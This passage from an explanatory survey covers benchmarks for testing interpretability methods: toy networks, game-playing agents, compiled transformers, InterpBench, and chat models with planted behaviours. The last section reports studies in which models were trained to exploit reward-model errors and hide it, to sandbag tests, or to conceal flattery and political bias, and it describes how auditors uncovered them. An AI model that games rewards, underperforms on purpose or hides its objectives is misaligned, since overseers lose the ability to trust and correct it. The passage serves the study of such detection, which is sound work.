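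For the more important of the two matrix families, the trace equals the number of positions in which c agrees with the correct answer, minus one. A correct candidate agrees in all five positions and scores 4, while one with two objects swapped scores 2. A network could get these same scores either by multiplying matrices or by counting agreements, which is how two teams could interpret them so differently.

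Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron compares a pair of those vectors. This explains both the matrix patterns and the cosets. It also explains why networks in the first study learned one matrix family much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the family learned more often and 100 for the other.

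The team then applied a harder test than goodness of fit. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation should give a high guarantee quickly. On 100 networks, checking all the inputs took 2.20 seconds on average, while the program took 0.75 seconds using the new explanation. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee did depart from the explanation. The coset account never gave a guarantee above zero, though Wu and colleagues note that this could be partly because the proof was cruder than necessary.

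They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account couldn't describe, and the results pointed the same way as before. An intervention that goes as predicted can therefore be weak support for an explanation, even when a failed prediction would count heavily against it.

Studying a single network would also have been misleading, because Chughtai and colleagues found that the matrix families a network used varied with its random starting weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists this as something researchers can only discover after training. Anyone who tests a method on such networks should train many of them, which takes little compute at this size.

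### When many explanations pass

Wu and colleagues reconciled two accounts by finding a better third one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would identify a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

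They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways, or roughly 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the steps of each, even with values patched in from other inputs. Both algorithms scored perfectly, in 159 different placements.

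Many of these explanations are probably near copies of each other, and a researcher might not care which of two similar circuits is "the" circuit. The result for the two algorithms is more serious because it concerns what the network computes, not only where the computation happens. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle.

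*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small example to show how different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and how interventions can partly solve this problem. Suppose a network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Node A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does node B alone. These two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't decide between them. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the full network's output to 1, which the circuit with only B can't explain. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both nodes.

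Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks differ greatly from language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size. Work in 2026 suggests that it doesn't disappear entirely:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed in structure but carried out the same function.
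- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, and its circuits were not interchangeable in function.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

One response is to make a weaker claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single example proves that some circuit of a given size is sufficient. To prove that no smaller circuit would do, a researcher must rule out every smaller one. Many papers need only the first claim. For instance, someone who wants to switch off a behaviour needs a circuit that works, and can accept that others exist.

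### Known boards in Othello and chess

In a board game, the position of the pieces is an obvious candidate for what a network should represent internally, while arithmetic tasks leave this open. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves from the board game Othello. The training data did not include board positions, but the researchers could compute the position after every move and train probes to read it from the activations.

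When discs were labelled black or white, linear probes got more than a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2% wrong, which suggested that the network stores the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked very well. The colour labels had recorded the true board, but in the wrong terms, because the network plays both sides in turn and "mine" and "yours" are more useful for that than colours.

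Both teams also edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. This is better evidence that the network uses the board representation than a probe's accuracy is, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, used board positions to score sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They listed thousands of properties of a position, such as a knight on a certain square. For each property, they found the SAE feature that detected it best and averaged the results. A second score measured how much of the board they could rebuild from features that were rarely wrong. SAEs did worse than linear probes on both, but the probes had the advantage of training on the true boards.

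These scores are more realistic than those from artificial data, because the network learned the features to perform its task. But an SAE's score counts only the properties on the researchers' list. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) also found that a chess model estimates the players' skill, which helps it predict their moves. If the list contained only piece positions, a feature for skill would not raise the SAE's score.

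Othello networks may not track the exact board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello models to predict whole boards. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed the same next moves as the true one. A model trained only to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish between two such boards. A benchmark that scores SAEs on recovering the true board would penalize an SAE for missing this distinction, even though the model may not make it.

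### Agents with a known reward

Training a game-playing agent resembles RLHF but takes less compute. The agent learns from a reward, often through PPO, the same algorithm that developers use on chat models. The experimenter knows every rule of the game, and the reward is written directly in code, so no reward model is needed to approximate what the designers wanted.

In a very small agent, analysis can link individual attention heads to specific behaviors. One researcher trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to cross a grid to a goal square while avoiding moving obstacles. The transformer also received a target reward, and it headed for the goal when the target was high and avoided the goal when the target was −1. Removing one head made it run into obstacles when the target was high, and removing the other could make it enter the goal when the target was −1.

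The agent saw each square as code numbers for its object and its colour. The square directly ahead changed the preference for moving forward over turning right by about

0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code.

A wall has codes 2 and 5, which gives −3.17, a strong push to turn away. The goal has codes 8 and 1, which gives 1.42. An obstacle has codes 6 and 2, which gives only 0.14, so this part of the network does almost nothing to avoid obstacles and the attention head has to do it. The numbering also led early versions of the agent to avoid both obstacles and the goal, because an obstacle's first code is three quarters of the goal's. The researcher called the work a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence, and had adjusted the training to get a model that was easy to interpret.

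In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a larger agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and saws to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could choose how many the agent trained on. They used gradient attribution to find which parts of the picture raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward. To check the result, they edited the weights so that the agent could no longer detect one kind of hazard. The agent then failed mostly because of that hazard.

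Researchers trained game-playing agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. They couldn't make sense of the features in agents trained on few levels. With more levels, the features became easier to interpret and the agents did better on new levels. The researchers proposed that interpretable features appear only when the training data are varied enough. An agent that sees 100 levels can memorise accidental details of each, but one that sees 100,000 does better by recognising obstacles such as saws. The evidence comes from one game and from people's judgements of what looks interpretable. Still, it is a reason not to blame a method for finding nothing in a network whose training data had too little variety.

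Knowing the reward doesn't reveal what an agent has learned to pursue. In CoinRun, agents are rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the far end of the level, so running to the end earns just as much. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin elsewhere after training, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents often ran past it to the end. The same ambiguity arises in a chat model that could have learned either to give correct answers or to agree with the user.

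More recently, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planning procedure. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would later step onto it and the direction in which it would push a box off it. The probes made good predictions before the moves took place, and the predicted routes improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving.

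High probe accuracy alone wouldn't prove that the agent plans, since a probe might detect features that only correlate with later moves. Bush and colleagues therefore added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to encode a different route, and the agent usually followed it. Sokoban provides the rules and the reward, but the plan labels come from the agent's own later behaviour, so it is a weaker source of ground truth about plans than Othello is about board states.

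### What carried over to language models

Induction heads are the best example of a finding from small models that also held in larger ones. These are the attention heads that continue repeated text, as in the earlier example of the name Dursley. Researchers at Anthropic first explained them in two-layer transformers without feed-forward blocks, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then reported heads with the same behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

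They also made a bolder claim, that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Their evidence for this was weaker in larger models. In small attention-only models they could remove the heads and measure the effect, but for the largest models they had mainly correlations. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later compared induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Removing function vector heads did more harm to learning from examples, especially in larger models. Induction heads are also present in larger models, but they matter less there than in small ones.

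A method that works on small networks can fail on language models. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) described activations using a new set of directions, chosen so that each direction in one layer would affect only a few in the next. On modular addition and a small image classifier, this gave simpler connections than principal component analysis, a standard method that picks the directions in which activations vary most. On language models it brought no substantial improvement, and the researchers concluded that it wasn't ready for them. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The method can use no more directions than a layer has dimensions, which is plenty for the five frequencies in the modular addition network but probably far too few for the features of a language model.

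Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, has warned against stopping at toy models. He thinks people drawn to theory often form elegant hypotheses about small networks and plan detailed research on them, but never plan to check whether real language models work that way. Real models are messy, and he considers this omission a crucial mistake.

Nanda's warning is about the missing step, and there is still a good reason to start with small networks. The dispute over permutation networks progressed because Wu and colleagues could check all 14,400 inputs and train 100 networks to see where each explanation failed. Two teams with the same kind of disagreement about a chat model could not have done this. A researcher who wants to follow Nanda's advice can use a small network to find out which tests expose a wrong explanation, then run those tests on a language model.

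## Transformers built to run a known algorithm

Researchers can choose an algorithm first and then build a transformer that runs it. This avoids disputes about how the network solves its task and gives circuit-finding methods a correct answer to recover. Making the transformer resemble one that ordinary training would produce is much harder than building it.

### Compiling a program into weights

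*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change each token's value separately, as a feed-forward block does. Select-aggregate operations choose a set of tokens for each position and average a value over them, as an attention head can.

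Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "x a c x" it works like this:

| Line of the program | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | token 1 | tokens 1–2 | tokens 1–3 | tokens 1–4 |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first builds a graph of the operations and lists the values each one can take. It then translates each operation into a ready-made feed-forward block or attention head, arranges these in layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the activations. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

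The compiled network for this program has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first feed-forward block writes `is_x`. An attention head in the next layer spreads its attention equally over the selected tokens, so at the third position it computes (1 + 0 + 0)/3. The remaining attention layer and feed-forward block are there only because attention and feed-forward layers come in pairs. They do nothing, so a method that assigns either of them a role is wrong.

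Compiled transformers look unlike most trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, so there is no superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that their attention is all-or-nothing and that they contain little beyond what the program needs. Compiled weights are so regular that Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, could train a model to translate them back into RASP. The model reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals.

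A method could therefore succeed on compiled networks by exploiting their tidy structure. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a minimum bar. They add that a method might also fail unfairly if it relies on something real networks have and compiled ones lack.

They tried to make the networks more natural by training a matrix to compress the activations into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. It dropped the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and let some of the position dimensions overlap. A network that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy but changed its method, and the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The compiled version had used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, while the compressed version seemed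 to store the target position as a single number. Even after this small amount of training, the program no longer reliably described what the network does.

### Training a network to follow the algorithm

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a way to train a network normally while keeping it close to a chosen algorithm. The experimenter first matches each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. Training then uses activation patching on both. It takes two inputs, a base b and a source s, runs the algorithm on b with one variable's value copied from s, and does the same to the matching part of the network. The loss is the difference between the two outputs:

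The interchange intervention training (IIT) loss compares the outputs of the algorithm and the network on pairs of inputs, b and s. The algorithm runs on b, but with its variable V set to the value it has when the algorithm runs on s. The network also runs on b, but with the part matched to V set to the activations it has when the network runs on s. The total loss is the sum of the losses between the two outputs over all the pairs used.

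Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x x a". Copying `is_x` from the source gives 0, 1, 1, 0, and the algorithm's output becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The network has to give the same four numbers when its matching block receives the source's activations. A network that counted some other way would probably get them wrong.

IIT only ever swaps the matched parts, however, so the rest of the network is free to do what it likes. Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. To put illustrative numbers on it, let the matched node A compute 3x, let the unmatched nodes B and C compute x + 2 and −x, and let the network add all three. With a base of 1 and a source of 4:

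| Swap | A | B | C | Network's output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A from the source | 12 | 3 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B from the source | 3 | 6 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

The network always gives the right answer and passes every test on A. But B and C depend on the input, and together they supply the 2. Anyone scoring a circuit-finding method on this network would penalize the method for reporting B, even though B affects the output.

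Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this:

strictness loss = Loss( correct output for b, network on b with an unmatched part from s ), summed over pairs of inputs.

With squared error, swapping B gives a loss of (8 − 5)² = 9. A third loss term trains the network to answer correctly when nothing has been swapped. The network can satisfy all three terms by making B equal 2 and C equal 0 on every input, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Strictness therefore stops unmatched parts from varying with the input, but they can still contribute a constant, as B does by supplying the 2.

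### The benchmark and its checks

InterpBench began with 17 models and now has 86. Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues trained 85 of them to follow programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection called TracrBench. The remaining model follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object of a sentence (the "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary"). The trained transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so the trained models include some heads that a method should exclude from the circuit.

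The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based models, each trained until it passed every swap test on held-out data, for matched and unmatched parts alike. The team then measured how often swapping a single node changed the output. In 11 of the models, swapping any circuit node always changed the output. Swapping a node outside the circuit changed it at most 9% of the time, and in 12 models the largest such effect rounded to zero. Networks trained with plain IIT had several nodes outside the circuit with large effects, so the strictness loss reduces those effects as intended.

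The circuit labels aren't perfect. One model copies its input, and at least one node in its official circuit has no effect, so a method that correctly leaves that node out gets a lower score.

Other ways of disabling nodes gave more mixed results. Replacing a single outside node's activation with its average over the dataset had almost no effect, but replacing it with zero sometimes did. In a model that compares open and closed brackets, zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of outputs. The constant node B would behave the same way, since its average is 2 and setting it to zero subtracts 2 from the answer. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable for this reason.

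Averaging all the nodes outside the circuit at once, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient by itself, gave a more worrying result. The 14 models that choose among categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The running-fraction model, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, fell to 0% when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the correct one, and reached 84% only with a generous tolerance of 0.25. Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues reply that disabling many nodes together produces activations unlike any the network normally has, and that realistic models would have the same trouble. They may be right, but a method that looks for a self-sufficient circuit could justifiably include extra nodes here, and the benchmark would count them as errors.

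Training may have contributed, because the original strictness loss swapped only one unmatched node at a time, so the others could compensate. Training for the 69 models added later swapped each unmatched node with a probability of 50%, often swapping several at once.

### How realistic the models are

For the running-fraction task, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues compared the weights of the SIIT model and the compiled model with those of a transformer that had learned the task in the ordinary way. The KL divergence from the ordinary transformer, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the compiled model.

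The researchers also compared how the networks behave under ablation. They ran ACDC, which searches for a circuit by repeated patching, on each kind of network at a range of thresholds, disabled whatever it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the results for SIIT models had a correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. Plain IIT did slightly better than SIIT on both comparisons, so SIIT's strictness may make its models a little less realistic, but the researchers consider the differences too small to support a claim.

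This is good evidence that the models resemble small transformers trained on the same tasks, but it doesn't show that they resemble a language model. When the team repeated the node-swapping test on GPT-2 small, using the published circuit for identifying indirect objects, swapping a node in the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a node outside it. Some outside nodes mattered more than some inside ones. Either the published circuit is incomplete or the computation is spread across many components that each contribute little. Both problems are much smaller in InterpBench models.

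### Ranking circuit-finding methods

Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues compared ACDC with four faster methods on the 16 models. Two are versions of subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over either nodes or connections to switch parts of the network off, with a penalty for keeping many of them. The other two are edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores each connection using a gradient estimate, and EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients.

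The score was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit connection above a randomly chosen one outside the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5. The table's last column gives the chance that ACDC's score on a random task beats the other method's score on a random task, with ties counting as half.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
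| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 54% |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 56% |

An earlier comparison, on circuits people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On the known circuits, ACDC did clearly better than the node version of subnetwork probing. Its advantage over the connection version is tiny and might not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The paper also concludes that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 tasks are too few to establish that.

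How the models were built may also have affected the ranking. The team found that the SIIT models had very small gradients, possibly because it had trained them to perfect scores. That would handicap methods that rely on gradients, such as plain EAP, which came last. EAP might do better on a network trained in the usual way.

A rerun two years later gives some reason to think the methods' ranking is fragile. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tested the same five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when they computed it from ten circuit sizes, and ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold. Plain EAP was only slightly behind the leading methods. The rerun used a different selection of models and a different procedure for turning scores into circuits, so it is hard to say which change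 improved plain EAP's result.

Tan and colleagues also show that AUROC can make a method look better than it is. The median circuit contains only 5.7% of a network's connections, so a method can score well by ranking most of the irrelevant ones low, even if it puts many wrong ones at the top. They trained a graph neural network on known circuits and had it predict the circuits of unfamiliar models. Its median AUROC was 0.946. When they allowed it no more connections than the true circuit has, a median of 53% of its choices were correct and it found 46% of the circuit. ACDC and plain EAP did better on both measures despite slightly lower AUROCs. Those two percentages are probably more useful than AUROC to someone who wants to read the resulting circuit.

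InterpBench also offers far fewer independent tests than its 86 models suggest. During their preparations, they set aside 48 of the 84 models that come from RASP programs because these had the same circuits as eight others. Many of the programs apply one function to each number, such as squaring or cubing it, and a single feed-forward block can do any of these. One more model was defective.

### Explaining the parts as well as finding them

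Circuit-finding methods identify which components matter, but not what they do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used the same 84 models to test the step of explaining what the components do. Because each model follows a program, they could trace every circuit component to a variable and write down the component's role. They labelled 163 components, an average of fewer than two per circuit.

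An AI agent received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It examined one component at a time, proposed a role for it, tested the proposal by intervening on the component, and tried again if the test failed. It then had to choose one of five role labels, describe the component in words, and say what task the whole network performs. Two AI judges scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted.

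Four agents, each using a different language model, chose the right label for 67–79% of components. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The agents' descriptions scored between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1, so they often had the right general category but the wrong details. The best agent identified the task in 83% of cases, but that figure is hard to interpret because an agent may be able to guess the task from the examples without looking inside the network.

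Khan and colleagues traced most of the stronger agents' failures to the testing stage, where the agents planned incomplete experiments or wrote code that crashed. This would have been harder to diagnose on a famous circuit, because an agent might remember the published explanation. They then tried the agent on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly, which is encouraging, although memory could have helped here.

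### Forced circuits and single tasks

The most basic objection to InterpBench is that its training forces a network to use a circuit that ordinary training might never produce. The compressed sorting network supports this objection, since its encoding departed from the program's as soon as training allowed it. SIIT also doesn't always succeed in imposing the circuit. When Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 further programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce the program's behaviour and one program didn't compile in time. A benchmark built from the remaining eight will favour algorithms that are easy to impose.

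A method meant to find whatever circuit a network uses should be able to find an unusual one, so transformers built to run a known algorithm are a good test for ACDC, which tests connections directly. They are a less suitable one for a method tuned to patterns in naturally trained networks, since such a method might fail on them and still be useful elsewhere.

The circuits also give no detail below the level of attention heads, because SIIT matches whole heads and doesn't constrain the steps inside them. The benchmark therefore can't score claims about what happens inside a head.

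The other main complaint is that these models are too simple. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark that includes a model of this kind, describes the tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Each InterpBench model does one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many subtasks. Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues accept this criticism and didn't test sparse autoencoders, because their models have too few features. They argue that a method that fails on such easy cases will not be faithful on a large model. This seems right for most methods, but some difficulties, such as the small gradients, come from the benchmark and might disappear on a larger model.

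Sceptics also warn against optimising for a score like this one, as developers do with coding benchmarks. A circuit-finding method could gain points on InterpBench by adapting to the way SIIT arranges a network, and nobody would notice until it failed on an ordinary model. The graph neural network of Tan and colleagues illustrates the risk, because it learns directly from circuits that SIIT produced. They limit their conclusions to models of this kind and leave tests on real ones to later work. A large gap in scores, such as the one between ACDC and node-based subnetwork probing, is still informative, but a gain of a few hundredths probably isn't, because the top method changes with how the score is computed.

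Builders have responded by trying to make the networks more realistic, and one follow-up project did this by trying to give them overlapping circuits. The researchers designed four small algorithms, including two that check brackets, and confirmed that a transformer could learn each one separately. They then trained several into one transformer, where the circuits shared a feed-forward block but used separate attention heads. They hoped that single neurons would learn to serve unrelated tasks, as they do in language models, so that sparse autoencoders could be tested on a network with known circuits. The project ended before they could check whether such neurons had appeared.

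## Chat models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by training one extra behaviour into a working chat model and giving the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is. The tool's uplift is how much more often investigators identify the behaviour with the tool than without it. A model prepared this way is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Planted behaviours are a compromise between networks built to run a known algorithm, which are small and do one task each, and the models people most want to explain, which can talk about almost anything.

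The experimenters know what they trained the model to do, but not how its weights produce that behaviour. They can check the claim "this model flatters its users", but not a claim about which circuit causes the flattery. These tests therefore measure whether a tool is useful, and only indirectly whether its output is accurate. An inaccurate account might still point an investigator to the right subject, and an accurate one might be too long to use.

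The idea came to chat models from image classifiers, where researchers had planted trojans, which are hidden rules that change a network's output when the input contains a certain trigger. A classifier with a trojan might label ordinary photographs correctly but call anything with a particular sticker on it a goldfish. In 2023 researchers planted 12 trojans of three types and tested whether interpretability tools helped people discover them. They tried 16 attribution and saliency tools on images that already contained the trigger, which a real investigator wouldn't have, and the tools still often missed it. They also tested methods that generate new images from the network itself and so don't depend on a dataset. Dependence on a dataset is also a problem with chat models, because a tool that reads activations on a fixed set of prompts may find nothing if none of the prompts involves the planted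 behaviour.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit the errors of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the company taught the model about 52 fictional biases that reward models might have. These included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and a preference for Python variable names in camelCase, although the usual style is snake_case. The project took several months.

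Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and failed despite extensive efforts.

This is weak statistical evidence that access mattered. If one of four equally able teams was bound to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much each contributed.

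SAEs helped researchers identify features that became active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even on harmless questions. But another technique needed no access to the model's internals. The researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide the objective only in the assistant's role, so it sometimes revealed it when writing as the user.

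An open copy of the model is a better test of what an SAE can contribute. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing the same 52 biases, then used DPO to make it exploit them and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited five biases left out of the DPO data, so it had learned something more general than the individual biases it was trained to exploit. The imagined-user technique did not work on this copy.

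They then looked at the SAE features that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it added a film recommendation or an unnecessary decimal place, and also on the documents that described the biases. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and somewhat to text about machine learning. Someone who already knew the answer could recognise it as the bias feature, but an investigator relying on its usual meaning might well have dismissed it. The researchers say they don't know whether it would have helped a team.

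Anthropic's investigators had an easier task in one respect, because their SAE had been trained on the documents about the biases. The replication used a public SAE that had not been trained on those documents, which is closer to what an outside investigator would have.

A later game with a different kind of planted behaviour left the value of SAEs just as uncertain. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the investigating team could not reliably identify them. The team didn't use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, researchers who knew the answers applied public SAEs to two of the models. They found features that an investigator might have taken as weak evidence of deliberate errors, but disagreed about whether this would have helped. Such findings are hard to judge because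 a relevant feature is easier to notice when one knows what to look for.

Unlike human teams, AI investigators can play the same game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes them playing the 2025 game. One agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings.

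Some of that rise could come from having more attempts. If four independent agents each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time, although the correct answer would still have to be identified. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to the agents' success. It also warns that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the success rates may not hold elsewhere.

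### AuditBench

Testing on one model with one planted behaviour can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench is a set of 56 test models covering 14 planted behaviours, with four models for each. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models were trained not to disclose their planted behaviour.

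Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI agent ordinary chat access and, in 12 of 13 configurations, an extra tool. The agent ended each investigation by listing ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, since an agent could guess "flatters the user" every time and sometimes be right. The comparison between tools is still fair because the same rule applied to all of them.

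Three of the tools change how the agent gets text from the model. Prefilling starts the model's reply with words the agent chooses. User persona sampling is the imagined-user technique from the auditing game. Text completion has the model continue raw text, without the chat format. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them, and returns the results to the agent.

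| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent did no better when it could prefill a reply itself, but it did much better with scaffolding in which another model prefilled replies many times.

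Averages across behaviours hide large differences. One planted behaviour is deferring to users who are wrong, the sycophancy discussed at the start. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 investigations with chat alone, and in 41 with summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program. For a model that withholds information from people who might harm animals, the same summaries reduced the agent's successes from 60 to 37. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and they suited some behaviours much better than others.

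The five white-box tools were an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes, in this case one associated with honesty or confessing.

These tools helped on only some of the models. On one group of 14, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On a second group of 14, the rate was about 34% with or without them, and on the other 28 models they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The groups contain the same behaviours and differ only in how the models were trained. Across all 56 models, the tools barely changed the average success rate. The activation oracle and steering towards confession did best, while the SAE and the logit lens were of little use on any group.

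The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the scaffolded tools could write prompts on any subject the agent suggested, whereas the SAE, logit lens and oracle read activations on 50 generic prompts chosen in advance. A model that is biased only when somebody mentions AI regulation may show little sign of it on generic prompts. An investigator might use the tools this way, so the result is useful evidence about the tools as they were built, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain.

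A tool's results can depend heavily on its version. Steering towards honesty came last in the table, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a different form of it on 28 of the models. The investigator found the behaviour in about 83–91% of runs, compared with 35–39% using the original honesty tool and 42–44% without steering. Scaffolded text completion had reached 83–87% on the same models. A white-box tool can therefore match the best prompting tool on these models, and the original ranking shouldn't be read as a general ranking of white-box against black-box methods. The paper attributes the improvement to both a new way of applying the steering direction and new example data for finding it.

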